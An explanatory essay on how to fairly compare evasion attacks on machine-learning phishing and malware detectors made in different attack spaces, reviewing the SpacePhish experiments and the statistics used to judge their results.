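# How to compare evasion attacks made in different attack spaces

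## Evasion attacks and the places where an input can be changed

Many security products use machine learning to separate malicious objects from benign ones. Developers use labelled examples (web pages, programs, records of network traffic) to train a classifier, a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a label. An evasion attack changes a malicious input after the classifier has been trained, to try to get it classified as benign. Poisoning attacks, which target the training data, are a different subject.

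The attack space of an evasion attack is the point in the detection pipeline at which the attacker's change enters. Most of the literature uses two attack spaces. The problem space is the set of real objects that a detector examines, such as web pages, programs or network traffic, and the feature space is the set of numerical vectors that the classifier receives. For example, the owner of a phishing site can edit the site, while a researcher testing the classifier can leave the site unchanged and edit the vector. In malware research the feature-space attacks came first, as *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) recounts, and they spare the experimenter the hardest part of the work, which is producing a modified program that still runs. Researchers compare attacks in the two spaces because they hope to learn whether a feature-space attack is a good stand-in for a problem-space attack.

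### From a web page to a verdict

A phishing page imitates a site that people trust to collect their passwords or card numbers. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) uses a real example whose address is 52 characters long, mostly a jumble of letters, digits and hyphens. Suppose someone follows a link to this page, and a detector inspects the page before it opens.

The detector takes as input a page's address and its HTML, the source code from which a browser draws the page. A feature extractor, the procedure that turns a real object into a feature vector, converts them into 57 numbers. Thirty-five describe the address, including its length, its hyphens and subdomains, and the age of its domain. The other 22 describe the HTML, including whether the page has a login form and how many of its links point to its own site. An attacker cannot control all 57 by editing the page, because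 a few depend on third parties such as DNS, the internet's directory of domain names.

The detector checks the vector's integrity before processing it further. A vector fails if it contains an impossible value or if its features contradict one another. An address of 20 characters, for example, cannot contain a word of 28. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) set the same two conditions for simulating attacks on network traffic, where a TCP packet cannot exceed 64 kilobytes.

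A vector that passes goes to the classifier, which in this example is a random forest. It combines the votes of many decision trees and outputs either "phishing" or "benign". This output usually depends on a score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold called the operating point. Operators usually set this threshold by how many false alarms they can tolerate.

Two rates describe how well the detector works when nobody tries to evade it. The true positive rate is the share of malicious samples that it detects, and the false positive rate is the share of benign samples that it wrongly flags. One dataset in *SpacePhish* holds 5,511 benign and 1,012 phishing pages. *SpacePhish* reserves a fifth of each for testing, or about 1,100 benign and 200 phishing pages. A random forest with all 57 features reached an average true positive rate of 0.97 and a false positive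 rate of 0.001, which is roughly six missed phishing pages and one false alarm per test.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked malicious samples that evade detection, and it means little without a description of the samples the attacker started from. Apruzzese and colleagues started from 100 phishing pages that their best detector had already caught. If that detector still caught 80 of them after they were changed (an invented figure), its true positive rate on the attacked pages would be 0.80 and the attack success rate would be 20%. But they sent the same 100 pages to nine detectors, and a weaker detector may miss some of them even unchanged. Counting those misses as successes would overstate the attack's effect.

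The operating point, the score at which the classifier raises an alarm, matters just as much to whether an attack succeeds. If a change lowers a page's phishing score from 0.9 to 0.6, the attack succeeds at a threshold of 0.7 but fails at 0.5, even though the page, the change and the classifier are the same.

### Objects, vectors and side effects

The usual notation for attacks in the two spaces comes from Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, who had software in mind but meant it to cover other domains too. An object $z$ belongs to the problem space. The feature extractor is a function $\varphi$ that maps it to a vector of $n$ real numbers, $x = \varphi(z)$. For each class $i$ the classifier computes a score $h_i(x)$, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. An attacker who wants the label $t$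 (here, benign) tries to make the following quantity negative:

$$f_t(x) = \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x) - h_t(x)$$

With two classes, this is the phishing score minus the benign score. A cautious attacker can aim for a value below $-\kappa$ for some $\kappa > 0$, so that a small change in the scores does not undo the evasion.

A feature-space attack looks for a vector of changes $\delta$ that minimises $f_t(x + \delta)$, subject to a set of constraints $\Omega$ on $\delta$. For example, each pixel value in an image has to stay between 0 and 255, and an experimenter working with software may allow features to be added but not removed. If the classifier is differentiable, the gradient of $f_t$ shows which way to change each feature value, so the attacker can use standard numerical optimisation.

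A problem-space attack has to work on $z$ itself. The attacker applies a transformation $T$, or a sequence of them, which adds, removes or modifies parts of the object and yields $z' = T(z)$. The extractor runs only afterwards, and what comes out is

$$\varphi(z') = \varphi(z) + \delta + \eta$$

where $\delta$ is the change that the attacker was after and $\eta$ holds the side-effect features, the features that change as an unintended result of changing the real object. Pierazzi and colleagues give the case of a program to which the attacker adds one call to a system function. The call is the feature in $\delta$. It also needs valid parameters and imported code, though, and these can register as features of their own.

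The phishing page is a smaller example of the same effect. Suppose the extractor counts only the characters and hyphens in the address, and the page starts at $(52, 3)$. The attacker wants to reduce the length to 20 and change nothing else, so $\delta = (-32, 0)$. This requires a different address, and if the new one has no hyphens, the extractor returns $(20, 0)$ and the side effect is $\eta = (0, -3)$. In the real detector, a new address can also change the features for digits, subdomains and domain age. These side effects do not follow the gradient, so they can make the page look more benign or more suspicious. The same addition to two different objects can also produce different $\eta$.

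(Even the count of characters depends on the extractor. *SpacePhish* puts the shortened address in its worked example at 14 characters, which leaves out the leading "https://" that the figure of 52 includes. Counted the same way, it has 22.)

Usually $\varphi$ has no inverse, so the attacker cannot find the best vector first and then compute the page that produces it. This is the inverse feature-mapping problem. *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on malware detectors, describes feature extraction as often lossy, and a lossy extractor gives many objects the same vector. For example, rewording a paragraph of the phishing page will probably not change any of the 57 numbers. There are also vectors that no object produces.

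An extractor that has no inverse can still be differentiable, and then the attacker can carry the gradient back through it to the object and see which parts to alter. This works for image classifiers because a picture already consists of numbers. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) even calls the distinction between the two spaces irrelevant in computer vision. It doesn't work for web pages, because hyphens can only be added to an address whole, and because the phishing extractor compares some quantities with fixed thresholds, so its output stays flat and then jumps. The attacker has to search, either by trying mutations and keeping those that help or by using the feature-space gradient as a rough guide to which real change to try next.

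Detectors that run a program and record its behaviour add a further difficulty, because the same program can make a different sequence of calls to the operating system each time. For such a detector, a program may not have a single feature vector. *Tarallo* (2025), which attacks detectors of this kind, evaluates five runs of every sample.

Most edits that would fool the classifier are useless to a phisher if they also ruin the page. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore ask anyone who designs a problem-space attack to spell out four kinds of constraint:

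- Available transformations: what the attacker is able to change. The owner of a page can edit its HTML but cannot make its domain older.
- Preserved semantics: $z'$ must still do what $z$ did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so the experimenter settles the point with a suite of tests. For phishing, the page must still work as a phishing page. Apruzzese and colleagues rule out a change from "go0gle.com" to "google.com" on these grounds, since the second address is the genuine one.
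- Plausibility: a person who inspects $z'$ should take it for an ordinary member of its kind. This often needs human judges.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive routine cleaning that involves no machine learning, such as the removal of dead code from a program.

Together these constraints form a set $\Gamma$, which is stricter than $\Omega$. So if the feature-space attacker finds the most confident evasion that $\Omega$ permits, the problem-space attacker can at best match it. This limit does not apply to attacks that only just cross the decision boundary, because $\eta$ can shift the result in either direction.

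Pierazzi and colleagues also prove two statements about when a problem-space attack exists. It exists only if some $\delta$ within $\Omega$ fools the classifier. It certainly exists if, in addition, the attacker knows a valid transformation for every permitted $\delta$ that produces exactly that $\delta$, with no side effects. Someone who can set each pixel of an image independently meets this second condition. Someone who edits software generally does not, although they can confine the search to features they know how to set exactly. A failure in feature space is therefore more informative about real objects than a success, because if no permitted vector evades the classifier, no real page will. This inference depends on $\Omega$, and an experimenter who forbids changes that real pages can undergo will overestimate robustness.

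### Three places to change a phishing page

Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan divide the feature space into two parts, before and after the integrity checks. A preprocessing-space change alters the feature vector before the checks, while the detector is still preparing it. An ML-space change alters the vector after the checks, immediately before it reaches the classifier. They also define a website space, which corresponds to the problem space of Pierazzi and colleagues. A website-space change alters the page before the detector receives it.

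| Space | What the attacker must control | Can the length feature become 20? | Can it become 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | The page | Yes, if the real address has exactly 20 characters | No |
| Preprocessing | The detector's extraction step | Yes, while the page keeps its 40-character address | No, the integrity checks reject it |
| ML | The classifier's input | Yes, while the page keeps its 40-character address | Yes |

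If the target URL length is 20, all three attackers can produce the same feature vector, provided that the other features also match. The classifier then gives the same output for all three, because its output depends only on the vector and not on how it was produced. Some changes made directly to the feature values are therefore realisable. A length of zero can come only from the ML-space, because every web page has an address with at least one character. The classifier has learned nothing about such inputs, so its output may be erratic, which often helps the attacker but does not guarantee evasion. All this assumes that the detector has integrity checks. Without them, the preprocessing-space and the ML-space are equivalent.

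The spaces also differ in how reliably a change reaches the detector's feature vector. Editing the page may have no effect, because the detector may not use the feature the edit was meant to change. A change made in the preprocessing space always reaches the vector, though it may not change the verdict. Attacks get harder to carry out from the first space to the last, and in the *SpacePhish* experiment they mostly did more damage too.

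A disagreement over feature-space evaluations lies behind this scheme. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan read Pierazzi and colleagues as saying that such evaluations are unreliable because some changes to the feature values have no counterpart in a real object. They reply that this inverse-mapping problem does not limit an attacker who can write to the detector's internals. For example, an intruder on a compromised device that runs its own phishing detector can interfere with any step, so even a zero-length address becomes a real attack. They therefore conclude that the earlier feature-space studies of phishing are valid.

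The reply is right about what is possible, but it requires, as they acknowledge, a stronger attacker and a more expensive attack. The older studies then have to be read as describing an intruder inside the detector, where the attacker might have been a phisher with a web page. Such intruders may rarely bother with evasion. In their 2021 paper on network detectors, Apruzzese and colleagues placed attacks that work only in feature space among the least realistic, since the attacker would first have to compromise the component that extracts the features. They added that someone who controls the detection system has more direct ways to get what they want. *SpacePhish* itself treats access to the detector's interior as unlikely for ordinary phishers, who spend little and expect most attempts to fail. A feature-space result can therefore describe a break-in or approximate what a phisher might do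 to a real page. The second reading needs evidence that some real page produces the feature vector.

For network detectors, *What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D’hooge and colleagues, 2026) defines a further space, the attacker's own host. A host-space change is a different set of operations that achieves the same goal, carried out on machines the attacker already controls. The attacker cannot change packets once they have left the host, or the records and vectors that the detector derives from them, so a host-space change generates new traffic from the start. A transformation, as Pierazzi and colleagues define it, instead modifies an existing sample.

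## What a comparison of two attack spaces is meant to measure

Suppose one researcher edits phishing pages and reports that a detector still catches 90% of them, while another edits feature vectors and reports that a detector catches 60%. The attack space may explain the gap, but so may anything else that differed between the two experiments. The detection rate under attack, meaning the share of attacked malicious samples that the detector still catches, depends on at least six things:

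$$R(s, d, \varphi, c, m, b)$$

Here $s$ is the attack space and $d$ is the dataset, including the malicious samples that the attacker starts from. The feature extractor is $\varphi$, and $c$ is the classifier together with its operating point. The class composition $m$ covers the ratio of benign to malicious samples and the mix of kinds within each class. The attack budget $b$ limits what an attacker may change, know, query or spend. A published detection rate is the value of $R$ at one setting of all six variables.

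### The fair contrast

Let $w$ stand for everything except the attack space, so $w = (d, \varphi, c, m, b)$. The fair contrast between the problem space $P$ and the feature space $F$ is the change in the detection rate when only the space changes:

$$\Delta(w) = R(P, w) - R(F, w)$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, the detector catches more of the attacked samples when the attacker works on real objects, so the feature-space attack does more damage. Retraining the classifier on a different random draw of the data changes both rates slightly, so a careful experimenter repeats the procedure and compares averages.

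Many papers report the fall in detection rate, $L(s, w) = R_0(w) - R(s, w)$, where $R_0(w)$ is the detection rate on the same samples before the attack. In a fair contrast, $R_0$ is the same on both sides and cancels, so subtracting falls gives a difference of the same size as subtracting rates. $R_0$ does not cancel across two datasets because the starting rates can differ. For example, a detector that catches 80% of attacked pages may have caught 97% or 82% before the attack, which would be a fall of 17 or 2 percentage points.

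The experimenter should give both attackers the same aim: which features to move, in which direction and how far. But the attackers should not have to deliver the same vector, since $\Delta$ would then be zero for any pair of spaces. The vectors can differ because a real edit has side effects, because it may miss the features it was meant to move, and because some vectors correspond to no real object. The comparison is meant to capture these differences.

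In practice, this takes a dataset that includes the raw objects. Apruzzese and colleagues add that the experimenter has to build a custom feature extractor and predict how edits to a page will change the extractor's output. Most public phishing datasets lack the data needed for a problem-space attack, and only half of the related papers Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed made their changes in the problem space.

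### Two spaces on two datasets

AlEroud and Karabatis (2020), in *Bypassing Detection of URL-based Phishing Attacks Using Generative Adversarial Deep Neural Networks*, produced phishing examples with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to make examples that another cannot tell from real ones. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, they evaded one detector in the problem space, trained on the raw web addresses in the PhishStorm dataset, and another in the feature space, trained on the precomputed features in the UCI dataset. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the two settings are not comparable.

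The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attack space, because the dataset, features and trained classifier changed along with it. The UCI dataset contains no addresses, so only its features can be edited. PhishStorm would have allowed both attacks, because a researcher can edit a raw address or extract its features and edit those. Running both attacks against one PhishStorm detector with the same budget would have given a fair comparison.

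AlEroud and Karabatis may not have meant to rank the two spaces. In their abstract, they claim that the generated examples fool black-box detectors, whose internals the attacker cannot see, including both simple detectors and more sophisticated ones that rely on similarities within an address. They do not compare attack spaces there. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, likewise lists the work as a black-box attack on the characters of a URL, with five types of classifier. So the objection applies to a reader who compares the two results to see which space is more dangerous, and it does not affect the claim that the attack works.

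An invented example shows how badly such a reader can go wrong. Suppose that somebody did run both attacks on both of two datasets, A and B, and found these falls in the detection rate, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Fall, problem-space attack | Fall, feature-space attack | Problem space minus feature space |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 | −15 |
| B | 25 | 40 | −15 |

On each dataset the problem-space attack is 15 points weaker. Now suppose that the only published results are the problem-space attack on B and the feature-space attack on A. The falls are 25 and 20, and the problem-space attack looks 5 points stronger. The misleading figure splits into two parts:

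$$\underbrace{L(P,B) - L(F,A)}_{25-20\,=\,5} \;=\; \underbrace{L(P,B) - L(F,B)}_{25-40\,=\,-15} \;+\; \underbrace{L(F,B) - L(F,A)}_{40-20\,=\,20}$$

The effect of the space is −15, and the effect of moving from dataset A to dataset B is 20. A reader who has only the two published results sees their sum, 5, and cannot separate the two effects, because 5 + 0 or 30 − 25 would give the same total. Repeating the two experiments many times would make the estimate of the total more precise but would still not separate the effects.

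A malware detector's true positive rate can differ widely between datasets even without an attack. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues trained detectors on 10,000 benign Android apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. They then kept the benign apps and replaced the malicious ones with 1,000 from Google Play. The true positive rate dropped from 0.964 to 0.846 with one set of features and from 0.883 to 0.734 with another. Google Play's web address was among the five features that most strongly indicated a benign app, so the classifier had partly learned which store an app came from. If a comparison used the first collection for one attack space and the second for the other, the true positive rates would differ by 12 to 15 percentage points before any evasion attempt.

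Al-Qurashi, Aleroud and colleagues (2021) used four datasets in *Generating Optimal Attack Paths in Generative Adversarial Phishing*. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, each dataset had a different set of features, so switching datasets changes both $d$ and $\varphi$, and no comparison across them can isolate the effect of the attack space. Here too the abstract makes a different claim, that attacks guided by feature-selection methods, which pick out the features most worth changing, evade detectors better than a generative network that perturbs features at random. A researcher can test that claim fairly by comparing the two methods within each dataset.

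### Which differences belong to the space

A comparison has to keep the differences that define the two spaces. One is the attackers' access, because with the same access they would be making the same attack. Another is whether a change has to pass the integrity checks, which it does in every space except the ML-space. If an experimenter checked the ML-space vectors too, the result would describe the preprocessing space.

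The dataset, class composition, extractor and classifier are confounds, meaning that they differ along with the attack space and may themselves cause the difference in results. In practice, a factor can be treated as a confound if the experimenter could swap it between the two attacks without changing what either attacker has to be able to do. For example, a phisher can edit a web page whether or not the detector was trained on PhishStorm, and a phisher and an intruder can face the same detector, trained on the same pages in the same proportions. UCI cannot support a problem-space attack, which limits researchers but does not affect what phishers can do.

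It is less clear whether an attacker's knowledge is part of the attack space. It may be, since someone who can write to the classifier's input can probably also read a good deal about the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues treat knowledge separately and compare spaces assuming that every attacker knows the same part of the feature set and nothing about the model or its training data. But one group of their website attackers also knows part of the extractor's low-level implementation, so the attackers are not all equally informed.

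Researchers who agree to hold knowledge fixed can still disagree about how much knowledge the attacker should have. In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) studied Android malware and assumed an attacker who has only some malicious samples and the target's feature set. They left out the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues because it assumes perfect knowledge, including the training data and the learning algorithm, which they regard as a different attacker. Arp and colleagues recommend testing against fully informed attackers where possible, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Apruzzese and colleagues consider such attackers extremely unlikely in phishing. Two studies that each hold knowledge fixed could therefore report different values of $\Delta$ because they fix it at different levels.

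Cost has two parts, and an experimenter can equalise only one of them.

 

The effort needed to gain access to a detector can't be separated from the access itself. But an experimenter can equalise what attackers can do after gaining access, for example by giving both the same number of queries to the detector or letting both alter the same number of features. It is sensible to do this and report the effort of gaining access next to $\Delta$, so that readers can weigh the damage against that effort.

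### Are feature-space attacks realistic?

Which contrast to choose also depends on who the feature-space attacker is supposed to be. Pierazzi and colleagues have in mind someone who must eventually produce a working object. For malware that object is a program, so a feature vector that no program produces is useless to this attacker. They count roughly 40 papers on malware among more than 1,600 on adversarial machine learning over six years, and many of the 40 cover only feature-space attacks.

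Berger and colleagues go further and write that feature-space attacks take no account of realistic constraints in the malware domain. Their example is a malicious app that uses one of the phone's sensors. Changing the sensor's feature from 1 to 0 in the feature vector is easy, but removing the sensor's use from the app may disable the malicious behaviour. The example is sound, but the general claim is too strong, because an experimenter can forbid the attack from removing features. The experimenter still has to guess the right constraints without building the modified malware.

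Apruzzese and colleagues replied that an attacker with write access to the detector needs no real object. By that reasoning, an earlier phishing study by Corona and colleagues, who altered vectors in the ML-space, describes a realistic attack. Such access is harder to get when the detector serves a whole organisation than when it runs on a single device, but Apruzzese and colleagues think it is feasible.

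An attack that works on real objects can also be unrealistic. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise three earlier problem-space attacks on malware detectors. One added entries that a routine check for unused permissions could remove, another left traces that simple tools without machine learning could find, and the third may have changed what the programs did. In any attack space, whether an attack is realistic depends on the attacker being considered.

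Both sides can be right because they need different comparisons. If the question is how well a feature-space attack predicts what a page's owner could achieve, the experimenter should allow only vectors that some real page could produce. If the question is how much an intruder gains from write access, the experimenter should drop that restriction, because being free of it is part of the gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that editing pages lowers detection by 5 points, editing vectors within realistic limits lowers it by 8, and editing vectors without limits lowers it by 40. The limited feature-space attack then approximates the real one fairly well, with an error of 3 points, and write access lowers detection by 35 points more than editing pages does. A paper that reports only one of these comparisons should state which limits it applied.

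### Attackers who come as bundles

A more basic objection is that the comparison may measure attackers who don't exist. A real attacker's access, knowledge and costs go together. A typical phisher controls a web page, knows little about the detector and spends almost nothing, while an intruder has paid heavily for access and can probably read most of the system. Equalising the two can produce an unrealistic combination. For example, the experiment by Apruzzese and colleagues includes an attacker who can write directly to the classifier's input but knows only some of its features and never sees its output.

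One reason is that a comparison of whole bundles does not tell the defender what to fix. Here are some more invented falls in the detection rate, in points:

| Access | Little knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Can edit the page | 5 | 30 |
| Can write to the classifier's input | 20 | 60 |

The phisher is at the top left and the intruder at the bottom right, 55 points apart. A defender choosing between keeping the model secret and protecting the pipeline from tampering needs the other two cells, because the 55-point difference doesn't show which matters more. Closing off write access saves 30 points against a fully informed attacker, and secrecy saves 40 against an attacker who already has write access.

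The table also partly supports the objection, because write access adds 15 points for an attacker with little knowledge and 30 for one with full knowledge. An experimenter who tests only poorly informed attackers will measure a gain of 15 points, and would be wrong to present it as the gain for a real intruder. Measuring the fair contrast at more than one level of knowledge, including the levels that real attackers are likely to have, avoids this error.

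The other two attackers could also exist. Some detectors that run on the user's device are open source, so the owner of a phishing page could study one in full without breaking into anything. An intruder might tamper with feature extraction on a device while the classifier runs on a remote server that the intruder can't inspect. These attackers may be rare, which affects how to weight the cells, but the experimenter can still fill them in.

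Arp and colleagues similarly accept controlled laboratory experiments as a legitimate way to examine one aspect of a system, but ask for a realistic evaluation as well whenever possible. Of the 30 security papers they reviewed, 47% relied on laboratory tests alone without discussing the practical limits. For attack spaces, their advice means reporting the fair contrast together with the results for whole, plausible attackers.

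Even the results for whole attackers don't measure how common each kind of attacker is. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that thousands of phishing sites appear every day, so an attack that takes few resources and has a small effect can still matter. At that volume, it could let more phishing pages through than a highly effective attack that almost no one has the resources to carry out.

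## An experiment on phishing websites that held data, features and classifiers fixed

Apruzzese and colleagues designed *SpacePhish* to make the comparison they could not find in the phishing literature. They attacked the same features in several spaces and tested the results on the same detectors. *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2023) extended the experiment with more attacks and published the experiment's averages and standard deviations.

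### Eighteen detectors and twelve attacks

Both datasets in the experiment include the address and HTML of every page, so the researchers could edit real pages as well as vectors. The first, δPhish, is the dataset from the earlier example. The second, Zenodo, originally held about 100,000 phishing pages and almost four million benign ones, and the researchers drew 2,000 of each at random.

On each dataset they trained three kinds of classifier: logistic regression, which adds up weighted features; a random forest; and a convolutional neural network. Each classifier had three versions, which used the 35 address features, the 22 HTML features or all 57, making nine detectors per dataset and 18 in total. A defender might choose a smaller feature set on purpose, since a detector that ignores the address is harder to fool with a new address. But a detector with fewer features can miss many more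 phishing pages. On δPhish the random forest catches 97% of phishing pages with all 57 features, 94% with the HTML features and only 45% with the address features.

The researchers repeated the procedure 50 times, each time training on a random 80% of the pages and testing on the other 20%. This produced 900 trained models in total.

The twelve attacks belong to four families:

| Family | Where the change enters | What the attacker knows |
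|---|---|---|
| Cheap website attack | The page | The detector probably uses the length of the address and the ratio of internal to external objects |
| Informed website attack | The page | The same, plus the thresholds that the extractor applies to these two features |
| Preprocessing attack | The vector, before the integrity checks | How the extractor works |
| ML-space attack | The vector, after the integrity checks | Which features describe the address and the HTML, but nothing about the classifier |

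Each family has three variants, aimed at the address features, the HTML features or both. No attacker can see the detector's output, so each makes only one attempt. The researchers compare attack spaces using the last three families, whose attackers have similar knowledge. They included the low-effort attack because they expect real phishers to prefer it.

All twelve attacks start from the same 100 phishing pages. The researchers edited the pages for the website attacks and the extracted feature vectors for the others. They sent all 1,200 altered samples to each of the nine detectors for that dataset. In the notation of the fair contrast, this keeps $d$, $\varphi$, $c$ and $m$ fixed while $s$ changes. The budget $b$ also varies, because the ML-space attacker can overwrite 47 of the 57 features at once.

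The preprocessing attack was the hardest to build. The researchers predicted which features an edit to the page would change, and wrote the predicted values into the feature vector at the end of preprocessing. They included side effects that work against the attacker. For example, the address variant sets 31 features, 11 of which move towards phishing. The result of a preprocessing attack therefore depends on the quality of the prediction as well as on the attack space.

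### How far detection fell

These are the average detection rates of the six detectors that use all 57 features, before the attack and under the variant of each attack that targets both the address and the HTML:

| Dataset and classifier | No attack | Cheap website | Informed website | Preprocessing | ML-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δPhish, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
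| δPhish, random forest | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| δPhish, neural network | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Zenodo, logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Zenodo, random forest | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Zenodo, neural network | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

Only comparisons within a row say anything about attack spaces, because the two datasets differ in other ways too.

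The ML-space attack did the most damage in every row. Its detection rate was lower than that of the informed website attack by a contrast $\Delta$ of between 32 and 92 percentage points. The exceptions are among the variants that target only one group of features. Write access achieves little if the classifier hardly needs the features that the attacker overwrites. When the ML-space attacker overwrote only HTML features, the random forest and the neural network on Zenodo still caught 92% of the pages. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that these models give little weight to the HTML. On δPhish, the random forest still caught 88% when the attacker overwrote only address features.

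The neural network on Zenodo caught 99% of the pages under the preprocessing attack and 83% under the informed website attack, so the attacker who could change values inside the detector did worse than the one who could only change the website. With address changes alone, the network caught 100% and 92%, respectively. Apruzzese and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. The preprocessing attack's side effects probably contributed, because some of the values it writes into the vector make a page look more like phishing.

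On δPhish, the random forest's detection rates under the two attacks were similar, at 0.92 and 0.86. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a well-made feature-space change can have the same effect as a real edit. The result gives some support to using feature-space attacks as a stand-in, but the agreement is uneven. Both rates were 0.90 when only the address changed, but they were 0.86 and 0.68 when only the HTML changed. Similar averages also don't show that the two attacks produced the same feature vectors, or even that the same pages evaded detection.

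The description of the preprocessing attack also contains an error. Yuan and colleagues list the same features and values for the address variant and the combined variant, but on Zenodo the random forest caught 65% of the pages under one and 21% under the other. Making the same changes to the same vectors would have given the same detection rate, so at least one of the lists must be wrong.

The researchers expected more knowledge and deeper access to make an attack stronger, and say that their results confirm this order. The table only partly supports that claim. On δPhish, the informed website attack did less damage to all three classifiers than the less informed one. It lowered the random forest's detection rate by only 3 points, compared with 18 for the less informed attack.

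Some website attacks made phishing pages easier to detect. On δPhish, the random forest that used only address features caught 56% of the original pages and 84% of the same pages with shortened addresses. The extractor helps to explain this. It scores each feature from −1 (typical of a benign page) to +1 (typical of phishing), and an address shorter than 53 characters scores −1 for length. Only 1,909 of the 6,523 addresses in δPhish are longer than 54 characters, so many of the attacked pages probably had the benign score already. For those pages, shortening the address left the length score unchanged and moved a separate feature, which detects shortened addresses, to +1.

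Detection also depends on which HTML edit the attack uses. The researchers had changed the ratio of internal to external objects with one kind of edit on δPhish and another on Zenodo, and Yuan and colleagues later swapped the two. On δPhish, the neural network that used only HTML features caught 79% of the pages with no attack, 35% after the original edit and 89% after the edit first used on Zenodo. Both edits targeted the same feature in the same attack space, so a single website attack is weak evidence of what website attacks in general can do.

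### A fall of three points

The cheap attack barely affected the random forest and the neural network on Zenodo, so Apruzzese and colleagues tested whether those small falls could be due to chance. They used Welch's $t$-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two groups vary equally:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average detection rates without and with the attack, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard deviations across trials, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of trials, both 50. The reference distribution for $t$ has

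$$\nu = \frac{\left(s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_1^2/n_1)^2}{n_1-1} + \dfrac{(s_2^2/n_2)^2}{n_2-1}}$$

degrees of freedom. The $p$-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the attack had no effect on the average. By convention, researchers call a result below 0.05 statistically significant.

The test gave $p = 0.221$ for the random forest and $p = 0.002$ for the neural network. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attack affects the network but not the forest, and their abstract describes some detectors as "immune".

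The published averages do not support that contrast. Both detectors fell from 0.97 to 0.94. What differs is the standard deviation under attack, which was 0.171 for the forest and 0.063 for the network. Without an attack, it was 0.009 for both. Putting these numbers into Welch's formula gives

$$t_{\text{forest}} = \frac{0.03}{\sqrt{(0.009^2 + 0.171^2)/50}} \approx 1.24, \qquad t_{\text{network}} = \frac{0.03}{\sqrt{(0.009^2 + 0.063^2)/50}} \approx 3.33$$

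which reproduces the reported $p$-values closely. The forest's result is not significant because its detection rate varied so much from trial to trial, and the average fall was no smaller than the network's.

The 95% confidence interval for the forest runs from a rise of about 2 points to a fall of about 8, and the interval for the network runs from a fall of 1 point to a fall of 5. The data are therefore consistent with no effect on the forest, but also with a larger effect than any in the network's interval. A significant result for the network and a non-significant one for the forest do not show that the two detectors differ. Showing that would require a test of the difference between the two falls, which are equal at the published precision.

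The large standard deviation is itself evidence against immunity. No trial can have a detection rate above 1. If the average is $\mu$ and the lowest rate in any trial is $m$, the variance can be at most

$$(1 - \mu)(\mu - m)$$

With an average of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.171, $m$ is at most about 0.46, or just under 0.50 allowing for rounding. At least one of the 50 forests must therefore have missed more than half of the attacked pages, which matters to a defender who trains and deploys only one forest. For example, 48 trials at 0.97 and two at 0.10 would produce almost exactly the published average and standard deviation.

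Showing that an attack has no meaningful effect requires an equivalence test. The experimenter decides in advance how large a fall would matter, say 2 points, and then checks whether the confidence interval lies entirely within 2 points of zero. The usual version uses a 90% interval, which for the forest runs from a rise of 1 point to a fall of 7, so the forest would fail the test.

### Fifty splits are not fifty experiments

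Welch's test treats the two sets of 50 detection rates as separate groups, as if one group of models had judged the original pages and another group the attacked ones. In fact every model judged both, so the natural quantity is the difference within each trial. A paired test takes the 50 differences, with average $\bar{d}$ and standard deviation $s_d$, and computes

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s_d^2 = s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 r s_1 s_2$$

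where $r$ is the correlation between a model's two rates. If models that do well on the original pages also do well on the attacked ones, $r$ is positive, the shared variation cancels and the test becomes more sensitive.

In this case, pairing by trial would have changed little. The forest's rate on the original pages hardly varies, so $s_d$ must lie between 0.162 and 0.180 whatever the correlation, and $t$ between 1.18 and 1.31. Pairing by page would be more informative. Suppose a model catches 80 of 100 original pages and 77 of the attacked versions. The attack may have let three pages escape and changed nothing else, or it may have let 20 escape while exposing 17 that the model had missed before. The net fall is 3 points either way, but the second attack is far more useful to a phisher who can find out which pages it helps. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for yes-or-no outcomes,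 uses the number of pages that escaped and the number that became detectable, and ignores the pages whose verdict stayed the same.

Overlap between the trials is a more serious problem. Each random split puts 80% of the pages in the training set, so any two training sets share, on average, 80% of their pages. The resulting models resemble each other, so 50 of them provide less information than 50 models trained on separately collected data. Welch's test and the ordinary paired test both assume independent trials, so they tend to overstate how precisely the experiment measured the fall.

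Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a correction for this. Suppose that the differences from any two of $J$ splits have correlation $\rho$ and that each has variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{d}) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

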